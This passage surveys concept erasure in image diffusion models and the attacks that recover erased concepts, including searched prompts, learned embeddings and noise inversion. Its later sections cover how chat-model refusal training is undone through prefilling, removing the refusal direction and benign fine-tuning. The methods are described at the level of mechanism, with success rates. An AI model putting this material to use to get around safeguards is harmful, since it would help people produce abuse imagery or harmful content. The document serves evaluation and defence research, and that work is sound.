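ESD reaches its new weights through many small adjustments. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates them directly, much as one can calculate the best straight line through a set of points. It changes only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a word's embedding into its key and value. For each of them, UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimises

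Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

W_old is the original matrix and E is the set of concepts to erase. For each concept in E, cᵢ is the embedding of its name and cᵢ* is the embedding of a replacement. P is the set of concepts to preserve, with embeddings cⱼ. The first sum makes each erased name produce the output of its replacement, and the second keeps the outputs of the preserved names unchanged. To erase McKernan's style, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues map her name to "art". For nudity, they use an empty prompt as the replacement.

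The minimum has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Computing it takes less than a minute. The matrix in the second pair of brackets must have an inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a follow-up on the same kind of edit, explains that an extra term in the objective guarantees this and also helps to preserve other concepts.

A toy case shows why the method has to compromise. Let every embedding and matrix be a single number, with W_old = 1. The erased concept has embedding 1 and should now give 0, while a preserved concept has embedding 2 and should still give 2. The solution is W = (0 × 1 + 2 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.8. The erased concept then gives 0.8, down from 1, and the preserved one gives 1.6 instead of 2. A single number cannot separate the two concepts. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which leaves much more room to separate concepts,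 but when two names have similar embeddings, erasing one still conflicts with preserving the other.

Erasing many concepts can also make the model worse at drawing in general. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased different numbers of artists out of 1,000 while preserving the others. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is better when lower. It was 14.49 for the unedited model, 15.09 with 100 artists erased and 72.40 with 500.

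According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any image generator, diffusion-based or not, whose cross-attention uses linear projections of this kind.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Both teams measured side effects by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time. With each edited model, they generated 500 pictures of each object, using the prompt "an image of a" followed by the object's name. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the requested object.

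| Object erased | Erased object: original | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine objects: original | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 77.4 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

Erasing the French horn with ESD-u reduced the model's accuracy on other objects, such as golf balls and chain saws, by about a third. Erasing the church did less damage but mostly failed, as the edited model tended to keep drawing churches without the crosses. UCE was far better at both removing the target and preserving other objects, even though the researchers gave it no list of objects to preserve.

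A stronger erasure makes the damage worse. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three strengths and measured how much accuracy the model lost on the ten kinds of object:

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but makes the damage roughly five times as large. Few developers would want that trade-off for a general-purpose model, though one building a drawing app for children might.

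Overall quality scores may not reflect this damage. On 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, FID improved slightly after ESD-u at strength 1, from 14.50 to 13.68, even though the same setting reduced the model's accuracy on objects by 7 percent. The researchers suggest that the score improved because the reference pictures contain no nudity.

Erasing a concept is most likely to damage closely related concepts. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, find that current methods can preserve everyday scenes, but that preserving Will Smith while erasing Barack Obama "remains unsolved". They attribute this to the distance between a concept and its replacement. Making "Obama" produce the output of a much more general word requires large changes to the weights, which also change the output for nearby names.

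Their own method pushes the erased name's keys and values away from their original direction, but only up to a set point, and penalises the edit if they lose more than 60 percent of their original similarity to a generic concept such as "person". It balanced erasure and preservation better than ESD, UCE and four newer methods on celebrities, artists and trademarked characters and products, but only matched the best of them on nudity. Most of these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, though the method also works on the newer FLUX.

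### Erasing a word or erasing an ability

An edit can break the link between a word and the images it produces, or it can reduce the model's ability to draw the concept at all. UCE and ESD-x can mainly affect the link, because they change only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the image model.

This would explain why UCE does better than ESD-u on objects but worse on nudity. Every prompt in the object test named the object, while the I2P prompts mostly don't mention nudity. On the I2P prompts, UCE reduced nudity by 49 percent and ESD-u reduced it by 64 percent in the same comparison. The two versions of ESD differ in the same way. At strength 3, classifiers flagged 23 percent of images from the sexual prompts after ESD-x and 12 percent after ESD-u.

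ESD-u changes more of the model, but its training still centres on one word. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how far the model's noise predictions moved for related words. The predictions shifted clearly for "nudity" and "naked" but hardly at all for "sexual" and "erotic". On prompts that had always produced nudity in the original model, the edited model still produced it 20 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time after an attack had optimised the prompts.

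Erasure spreads to some other wordings. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The unedited model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They take this as a sign that ESD responds to meaning and not just to particular words, which seems fair. But the edited models still drew the tower nearly half as often as the unedited one, so the edits clearly did not remove the knowledge of what it looks like.

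The training target also gives a reason to doubt that the concept has been removed. In the worked example, the word "nudity" added 0.3 to the prediction before the edit and subtracts 0.3 after a perfect edit. The edited model must still represent the direction of nudity to steer away from it, whereas a model trained without nude images would have no such direction. UCE doesn't store the reversed difference, because it maps the word to a neutral output, but it leaves the drawing layers unchanged.

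*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between avoidance methods, which guide the model away from a concept, and methods that destroy the concept. Chatthee and colleagues classify the early guidance-based methods as avoidance and describe them as hiding concepts. ESD is therefore much closer to suppression than to removal.

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD removes concepts permanently and that users cannot circumvent it even with access to the weights. However, they tested it only with ordinary prompts, and anyone with the weights can also train them further.

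### Concept suppression in released models

At least one developer suppresses concepts in the models it releases. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an image generator with 32 billion parameters and public weights, reports "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" to suppress certain concepts. The aim is to prevent child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The card does not name the technique, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles ESD or UCE. NVIDIA's copy of the card for an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], describes the same kind of fine-tuning.

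Besides suppression, the company filters explicit pictures out of the training data, though a model can still combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture. FLUX.2 [dev] also comes with filters for prompts and images, and its licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand. The company says it may contact known users at random to verify this, a step Stability AI never took with its optional checker, but the licence won't stop people who are willing to break it.

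Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports how well the suppression worked in tests by an outside firm, Cinder, with human reviewers judging the results. Cinder tested successive versions of five FLUX.2 models, and several competitors, with nearly 4,000 prompts in total. Some prompts asked for forbidden pictures directly, while others disguised the request, built it up from harmless parts or asked the model to undress someone in an uploaded photograph. The fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models allowed less than a tenth as many successful attacks as other popular open models.

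This is a harder test than I2P because the prompts were adversarial and people rather than a detector judged the outputs. But Black Forest Labs commissioned it, and the comparison with competitors covers the company's whole approach, including its choice of training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of suppression.

The evaluation also did not measure how well the suppression survives further training by users. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs, but gives no figures. Further training is a normal use of these models. The company's October announcement of a smaller model, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), presents a base version built for fine-tuning. From the first day, public tools supported training LoRAs on it, which are small sets of additional weights that teach a model a new subject or style.

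## Tests that recover erased concepts from image models

Erasure methods such as ESD and UCE mostly stop a model from drawing a concept when the prompt names it. Researchers test whether the model can still draw the concept by looking for another input that brings it back: an unusual prompt, an artificial word learned from pictures, or particular starting noise. A prompt can work on a hosted service, but an attacker usually needs the model file to learn a word or work out the noise. Artificial words and starting noise also give the model more information than a prompt does, which makes a recovered picture harder to interpret.

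### Prompts found by search

Three attacks from 2023, Ring-A-Bell, Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, search for prompts automatically. Ring-A-Bell needs the least access, because its search uses only a text encoder and the attacker doesn't need the erased model until the prompt is ready. It represents the concept as the difference between the text embeddings of prompts with and without that concept, then searches for a string of tokens whose embedding includes this difference.

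Prompting4Debugging uses the weights of both the edited model (θ) and the original (θ*). It looks for a text c′ that minimises

‖ε_θ(xₜ, c′, t) − ε_θ*(xₜ, c, t)‖²

so that the edited model responds to c′ as the original responded to the concept's name, c. UnlearnDiffAtk does without the original model. It adds known noise ε to a picture of the concept and minimises

‖ε_θ(xₜ, c′, t) − ε‖²

The idea is that if a text helps the model remove noise from a nude picture, the model connects that text with nudity. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) derive this from Bayes' rule in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label for a picture is the one with the smallest noise-prediction error.

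The first erasure methods did badly against these attacks. When Li and colleagues reran the attacks on models with nudity erased, Prompting4Debugging succeeded on 88 percent of prompts after ESD and 94 percent after UCE, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 73 and 80 percent, respectively. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 36 percent after ESD and 96 percent after UCE. Chatthee and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk took only about ten minutes on average against ESD.

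Recovering an erased concept with a prompt is good evidence that the concept is still in the model, because a prompt holds so little information. When the target was nudity, Yin and colleagues let the two weight-based attacks add five tokens. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so five tokens carry at most 78 bits, about as much as ten typed characters. That is too little to specify the pixels of a nude figure, so the edited model must still contain the information needed to generate one. The edit has only stopped some prompts from producing it.

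### An artificial word learned from pictures

Concept Inversion, also from 2023, searches beyond the text encoder's existing vocabulary. The encoder first uses a table to convert each token into a list of 768 numbers. Textual inversion, a popular technique for personalising image models, adds a new token and adjusts only its numbers until prompts containing it reproduce a set of reference pictures, such as photos of the user's dog. Concept Inversion applies this technique to an erased model, using pictures of the erased concept as the reference.

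Erasure methods that resist searched prompts can still fail against Concept Inversion. AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts. In Yin and colleagues' tests on nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 21 percent of the time, while Concept Inversion succeeded 58 percent of the time. This is probably because real tokens occupy only scattered points in the embedding space, and Concept Inversion can also use the points between them. An embedding that matches no real word can then still bring the concept into the image through cross-attention.

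### Starting from a picture instead of text

A diffusion model normally starts from random noise. With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, so researchers can run the process backwards to find the noise that would produce a given picture. This is called inversion. To test whether a model has erased a concept, they invert a picture of the concept and run the model from the resulting noise with an empty prompt. Because the prompt doesn't name the concept, an edit that only blocks the name has no effect.

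Each backward step has the form

xₜ = a × xₜ₋₁ + b × ε_θ(xₜ, t)

where the noise schedule fixes a and b. The difficulty is that xₜ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut feeds xₜ₋₁ to the network instead, and the small errors add up over many steps, especially without a prompt to guide the predictions. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, replaced the shortcut with a search that adjusts xₜ until the two sides agree, before moving on to the next step.

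Inversion is not a very attractive way to get forbidden pictures, because the attacker must already have one. It is more useful for probing the layers that generate the image, and for services that let users upload pictures to edit.

### M-ErasureBench

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of input on the same erased models. They erased ten everyday objects, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler, which adds small modules to the model and trains them against adversarial prompts. For each object, they wrote five simple prompts and ran each with 30 random seeds. They then used the unedited model's pictures as references for learning embeddings and for inversion. An object detector counted how often the erased object reappeared.

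| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, with slight noise added to the reference pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Noise inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
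| Noise inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The unedited model drew the object for 96.1 percent of the plain prompts, so all three methods suppress it well on those prompts. Automobiles were an exception to these averages, still appearing in 44 to 59 percent of pictures. Ring-A-Bell undid much of the suppression for ESD and UCE but had no effect on Receler. Embeddings learned on the erased model brought the object back nine times in ten for ESD and UCE, and more than half the time for Receler.

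An attacker who can't obtain the erased model can learn the embedding on the public original, but this works less well, probably because the embedding ends up close to the object's ordinary name, which the edit already blocks. Adding a little noise to the reference pictures moves the embedding away from that name and raises the rate for ESD from 41 to 74 percent.

Inverted noise brought back erased objects with every method. UCE did equally badly whichever model computed the noise, because it changes only how the model responds to words, so with an empty prompt the edited model behaves almost exactly like the original. Even noise computed with a slightly different model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, brought the objects back in 78 to 90 percent of pictures. Naming the object in the prompt restored some of the suppression. With noise inverted using the erased model, the rate fell to 57 percent for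 ESD and 60 percent for Receler, but stayed at 91 percent for UCE.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which works during image generation. At one step it uses cross-attention to find the region of the image that belongs to the erased concept and replaces that region with fresh noise. In the empty-prompt test with noise from the erased model, this cut the rate to 35 percent for ESD, 42 percent for Receler and about 54 percent for UCE. IRECE needs no retraining, so an image-editing service could add it easily. But home users can skip it, as they can Stable Diffusion's safety checker, because both are separate steps.

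### Does the attack supply the concept itself?

These tests may not show that a model has retained an erased concept, because the test itself can supply the missing information. If a researcher uses pictures of a horse to adjust 768 numbers until the model draws one, the information about the horse may be in those numbers. Textual inversion was designed to introduce subjects the model has never seen. The objection is stronger for methods that invert a picture into starting noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, and the starting noise is the same size, so it has room for the whole picture.

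In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction by inversion "definitive proof" that visual knowledge of the erased concept persists. In August, much the same team tested a control, a diffusion model with random weights that had never learned anything. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that unconstrained inversion can reconstruct the target concept even from this model. A recognisable picture alone therefore does not prove that a model has retained the concept.

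*TINA+* tries to rule out such false recoveries by checking the path from picture to noise. In normal diffusion, a picture x₀ at step t looks like

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

where ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. The average squared value of its entries should then be about ᾱₜ times that of x₀, plus 1 − ᾱₜ. If the entries of x₀ have an average square of 0.8 and ᾱₜ is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08 + 0.9 = 0.98. The spurious paths fall far below this level, so the improved attack penalises any path that does. According to Xiang and colleagues, the constraint suppresses the false reconstructions while the attack still recovers concepts from erased models.

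M-ErasureBench used the standard shortcut for inversion, which is less flexible than *TINA*'s search. But it did not test an untrained model for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 93 to 95 percent reflects knowledge that the erased models kept.

A model with random weights is also a rather weak control, since it can't draw anything. A much better control would be a model trained the same way as the erased one, on the same data minus every picture of the concept. It would have learned legs, manes and fields, for example, but not horses. Researchers could run the same attack on both models and count only the difference in success as knowledge the erasure left behind. This would take a lot of compute for Stable Diffusion but would be feasible for a small model and simple objects.

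Two easier checks would help show whether a recovered concept came from the model or from the learned embedding. Testers can measure how well the technique teaches the model a subject that did not exist until after its training, which gives a baseline for what an embedding can supply. They can also look for variety in the generated images. If an embedding learned from pictures of one brown horse in profile produces grey horses seen from the front, the model must have contributed something.

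Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers filtered explicit pictures out of its training data. Li and colleagues attacked the model without applying any erasure method, and Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 96 and 97 percent of prompts, respectively. This shows that such partial filtering gives little protection against prompts found by search. But 2.1 probably can't serve as a control that never learned the concept of nudity, because its predecessor, 2.0, drew many exposed bodies on ordinary prompts despite similar filtering.

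### Training against the attacks

Adversarial erasure makes the attack part of the training. Each round has two stages:

1. With the weights fixed, a search finds a prompt or embedding that still brings the concept back.
2. With that input fixed, training changes the weights so that the input no longer works.

The next round searches the updated model, and the process repeats until the search finds little or training runs out of rounds. The method's main weakness is that training blocks the ways to recover the concept that this search can find, but another kind of search may find others.

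AdvUnlearn adds adversarial prompts to an erasure objective like ESD's and uses a retain set to protect other content. Yin and colleagues timed it at 1,170 minutes for one concept, most of it spent searching for adversarial prompts. STEREO searches with Concept Inversion instead, so it also trains against learned embeddings. It runs two rounds of search and erasure, then a final round of training, and took 40 minutes in the same comparison.

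S-GRACE, by Yin and colleagues, is one of two newer methods that try to get more from each search. It saves time by evaluating each search on a single noisy picture. On its own, this produces poor adversarial embeddings that drift away from the concept, so S-GRACE adds a term that keeps the embedding close in meaning to the concept's name, as judged by the original text encoder. The term cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 74 percent to 13 percent. The whole procedure takes four minutes.

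AEGIS, from Li and colleagues, searches for an embedding near the centre of the whole group of words related to "nudity" and steers the model away from that, whereas ESD uses only the single word. When Li and colleagues removed this new target, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 8 to 52 percent. Instead of using a retain set, AEGIS holds the weights near their original values, and adjusts how strongly it does this at every step to interfere less with the erasure.

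The table gives the results for nudity from both sets of tests. A lower FID means better pictures.

| Tests | Model | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-GRACE | Unedited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.05 |
| S-GRACE | AdvUnlearn | 19.7% | 21.1% | 16.9% | 15.04 |
| S-GRACE | STEREO | 29.6% | 31.0% | 7.8% | 15.70 |
| S-GRACE | S-GRACE | 14.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% | 15.01 |
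| AEGIS | Unedited | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.70 |
| AEGIS | AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.34 |
| AEGIS | STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.27 |
| AEGIS | AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.43 |

In each set of tests, the testers' own method performs best. The figures for AdvUnlearn also differ by a factor of three or more between the sets. This is probably because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, while AdvUnlearn seems to work better on the text encoder.

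S-GRACE also trains only the text encoder. Yin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because other models that share the encoder can use the edited version. But the denoising network is unchanged, so someone with the model file could restore the unedited model by putting back the original encoder, which is public.

Results vary by concept. With S-GRACE, none of the three attacks recovered Van Gogh's style, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 38 percent of the time for violence and 73 percent for illegal activity. The embeddings found during training represented these broad concepts poorly, so training against them gave less protection. With AEGIS, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 12 percent of the time for Van Gogh and 6 percent for churches, but Prompting4Debugging still reached 36 and 28 percent.

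The methods differed more under Concept Inversion. In Yin and colleagues' tests, this attack recovered nudity 60 percent of the time from S-GRACE, slightly more often than from AdvUnlearn, but only 6 percent of the time from STEREO, the method trained against it.

### What robustness costs

A low attack success rate means little without a measure of what the model can still draw, because a model that can't draw anything would also resist these attacks. When Yin and colleagues removed the part of S-GRACE that protects other concepts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to zero, but image quality worsened, with FID rising to 87.

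STEREO raises FID only from 14.05 to 15.70, which suggests little harm to image quality. Chatthee and colleagues found much more harm using CMMD, a newer measure that compares the edited model's pictures with the original model's for the same captions. Lower scores are better, and STEREO scored 139, compared with 14 for ESD and 4 for UCE. However, STEREO resisted attacks far better than ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8 percent of the time and Concept Inversion 4 percent, compared with 92 and 69 percent against ESD. DUO, which trains the model on preferences between pictures, may offer a better tradeoff. It had a CMMD of 6 and reduced Concept Inversion's success rate to 1 percent, although UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 47 percent of the time.

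### VisualErase: training on pictures instead of prompts

Methods that train against prompts and embeddings do little to stop inversion. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the constrained *TINA+* attack on models with Taylor Swift erased. It succeeded 94 percent of the time against STEREO, where none of six text-based attacks had succeeded. For Van Gogh's style, it succeeded 46 percent of the time against STEREO and 68 percent against AdvUnlearn, compared with 76 percent for the unedited model.

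Their own method, VisualErase, trains on pairs of pictures. One shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it, such as the same person with clothes on. Ordinary diffusion training teaches the model to predict the noise that leads back to the original picture. VisualErase swaps in the noise that would lead to the edited copy x₀′:

target = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ × x₀′) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

For example, if √ᾱₜ = 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱₜ) = 0.6, a number in the picture with an original value of 1 and noise of 0.5 has a noisy value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the edited copy has 0 in that place, the target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83. A model that predicts 1.83 subtracts 0.6 × 1.83 ≈ 1.1 from the noisy value and gets the edited value, 0, instead of the original 1.

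The model learns this both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt, and the empty prompt matters more. For Van Gogh, *TINA+* still succeeded 66 percent of the time after training with captions alone, but 2 percent of the time after training with the empty prompt alone. When Xiang and colleagues changed only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the ones that UCE edits, the attack succeeded 46 percent of the time. Changing only self-attention, which handles relations within the picture, reduced that to zero. This is some of the clearest evidence that much of the model's information about a style is stored outside the layers that process the prompt.

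With the full method, all seven attacks had a success rate of zero for Van Gogh and at most 8 percent for Taylor Swift. FID was 14.7 for Van Gogh, 13.8 for Taylor Swift and 15.5 for nudity, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model.

These zeros warrant caution. The same group designed the inversion attack and the defence, and did not adapt the attack to the defence. None of the seven attacks changes the model's weights, though Weng and colleagues cite earlier work that revived erased concepts by fine-tuning on a few samples. A model that reliably adds clothes to a half-finished nude image must also, in some sense, still detect nudity. VisualErase may have trained the model to avoid nudity very thoroughly without erasing the concept, and a short round of fine-tuning would be a good way to test this.

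### How the detector changes the score

Most nudity tests count an attack as successful when the detector NudeNet finds an exposed body part. Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet also flagged male torsos, armour, puppets and blurred patches. They built a stricter test that combines NudeNet with a model that answers questions about images, and counts only clearly recognisable explicit anatomy. The table shows the scores from both methods for the same attacks.

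| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk, strict judge | *TINA+*, NudeNet | *TINA+*, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 39.8% | 100% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

ESD fails against three out of four searched prompts according to NudeNet, but stops almost all of them according to the strict judge. The true failure rate is probably somewhere in between, because NudeNet overcounts failures and the strict judge undercounts them. On 83 pictures with reliable labels, the strict judge raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 real cases. NudeNet's results also put VisualErase slightly behind AdvUnlearn and STEREO on searched prompts, but the strict judge's results do not.

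The inversion results are more robust. Under the strict judge, *TINA+* recovers nudity from ESD, AdvUnlearn and STEREO about as often as from the unedited model. These methods may have changed how the model responds to text, but they had no visible effect on recovery by inversion.

### The same attacks against filters

None of these comparisons tests a filter as a safeguard, so they don't directly measure how well one would block the same prompts. But Yin and colleagues' nudity tests count a picture as a success only if NudeNet, itself an image filter, flags it. A hosted service that ran NudeNet on its output at the same threshold would therefore have blocked all of those pictures. The puppets and armour suggest that it would also have blocked some harmless ones.

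The filter may still be beatable, since these attacks weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about it would look for explicit pictures that it misses, much as *SneakyPrompt* looks for prompts that pass a text filter. That search is harder because it has to satisfy two conditions at once. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model can remove the filter and also use learned embeddings and inverted pictures, the inputs that most erasure methods handle worst.

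## Refusal training in chat models, and unlearning as a jailbreak defence

Unlike image generators, chat models can decline a request in words, and developers train them to do so. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then train it on people's preferences between answers, using either reinforcement learning or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

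### Training a model to prefer the refusal

Each DPO example consists of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In safety training, the request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, averaged over all the examples:

L = −log σ( β log [P_θ(y_s | x) / P_ref(y_s | x)] − β log [P_θ(y_h | x) / P_ref(y_h | x)] )

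The symbols mean the following:

- x is the harmful request, y_s is the safe answer (the refusal) and y_h is the harmful answer.
- P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives the whole answer y to the request x.
- P_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
- β is a positive number that sets how quickly the loss levels off as the two answers move apart.
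- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal 20 times as likely as before and the harmful answer one twentieth as likely. The logarithms are then about 3 and −3, and their difference is 6. With β at 1 the loss is 0.002 and can barely fall further, but with β at 0.1 it is still 0.44, so training keeps making the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

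DPO changes which answer the model is likely to give. Its loss depends only on the probabilities of the preferred and harmful answers, so training can reduce the loss without removing the knowledge behind the harmful answer.

### The first few words

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.8 to 0.008 therefore makes the whole answer 100 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. So training can reduce the loss a great deal by changing only how answers begin.

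Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's response. Guo and colleagues compared next-token probabilities before and after alignment at each position in harmless text, and found the same pattern. It may therefore be a general feature of this kind of fine-tuning rather than specific to refusals.

If refusals depend on the opening words of an answer, an attacker who writes those words should be able to avoid them. In a prefilling attack, the attacker does this and lets the model continue. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a refusal-trained model from Meta. The model complied with 12.4 percent of harmful requests when asked directly and 84.9 percent when the answer was prefilled. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow prefilling, but anyone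 with the weights can do it.

### One direction in the activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. The numbers are the model's activations. A direction is a fixed list with the same number of entries. For a hidden state h and a direction r of length 1, the product h · r measures how far h points in the direction r.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. People with access to the weights have since published versions of many models with that direction removed. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested some of these in *GRP-Obliteration*. The original GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, complied with almost none of the harmful requests in two common test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The modified version complied with 98 percent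 in each, while its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 79 to 78 percent.

However, a model can comply without giving a useful answer. The modified model scored only 18 percent on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also measures how specific and convincing an answer is.

The two explanations are compatible. The direction could be the model's internal signal that it should refuse a request, and that signal could mostly affect the opening words of the response. Either way, refusal looks like a fairly small addition to a model that can still write the harmful answer.

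### Losing refusals through fine-tuning

A little further training can undo refusals. In early 2026, Guo and colleagues reported fine-tuning 13 open models, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, on 1,000 samples without any harmful content, and three commercial models from Google and OpenAI on a larger version of the same data. The share of harmful requests that the models handled safely fell by about 50 percentage points on average. On AdvBench, it fell from 94 to 34 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from nearly 100 to 54 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

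Guo and colleagues designed their data to disrupt refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning also made the models less safe. On Sorry-Bench, another set of harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score from 79 to 35 percent, while the special data lowered it to 14 percent. For Qwen2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score more than the special data did. The researchers did not try to preserve the models' general abilities, so it is unclear from these scores how competent the harmful answers were.

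Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft needed only one training prompt, about a relatively mild kind of harm and without an example answer, to weaken a model's refusals. They tested the method on 15 models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance on Sorry-Bench rose from 13 to 93 percent. The increase spread across the benchmark's 44 categories, most of them unrelated to the training prompt. The models' general abilities typically stayed within a few percent of their original level.

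These results are good evidence that refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. One mild prompt can't supply information about dozens of other kinds of harm, so the content of the new answers must come from knowledge already in the model.

Microsoft (2026) adds that, despite its findings, safety training meaningfully reduces harmful output in many deployed systems. The company advises developers who adapt a model to test its safety again afterwards. This advice also matters for developers with no harmful intent, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a chat model on medical questions.

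### Safe Unlearning: training against the answer

Jailbreaks can disguise the same request in many ways, but the successful ones usually produce much the same answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, take this as a reason to train against the harmful answers themselves. Training a model only to recognise harmful requests may leave it open to new disguises. If a model can no longer produce the answer, it shouldn't need to recognise the request.

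Their method, Safe Unlearning, adds three losses together. One raises the probability of a refusal, and another preserves ordinary conversation. The third lowers the probability of the harmful answer:

L_h = −log σ( −β log [P_θ(y_h | x) / P_ref(y_h | x)] )

This is the DPO loss without the refusal term. It also solves a problem with gradient ascent, which keeps pushing the answer's probability down just as hard however unlikely the answer becomes, and can ruin the model. With this loss, the push is proportional to σ(β log [P_θ / P_ref]). When β is 1, that factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 once the answer is 100 times less likely.

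Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 1,000 ordinary conversations, with no jailbreak prompts. They tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GCG uses the model's weights to search for a string of text to add to the request, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The last column covers 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

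| Training | Plain requests | Hand-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 25% | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Supervised refusals | 17% | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% |
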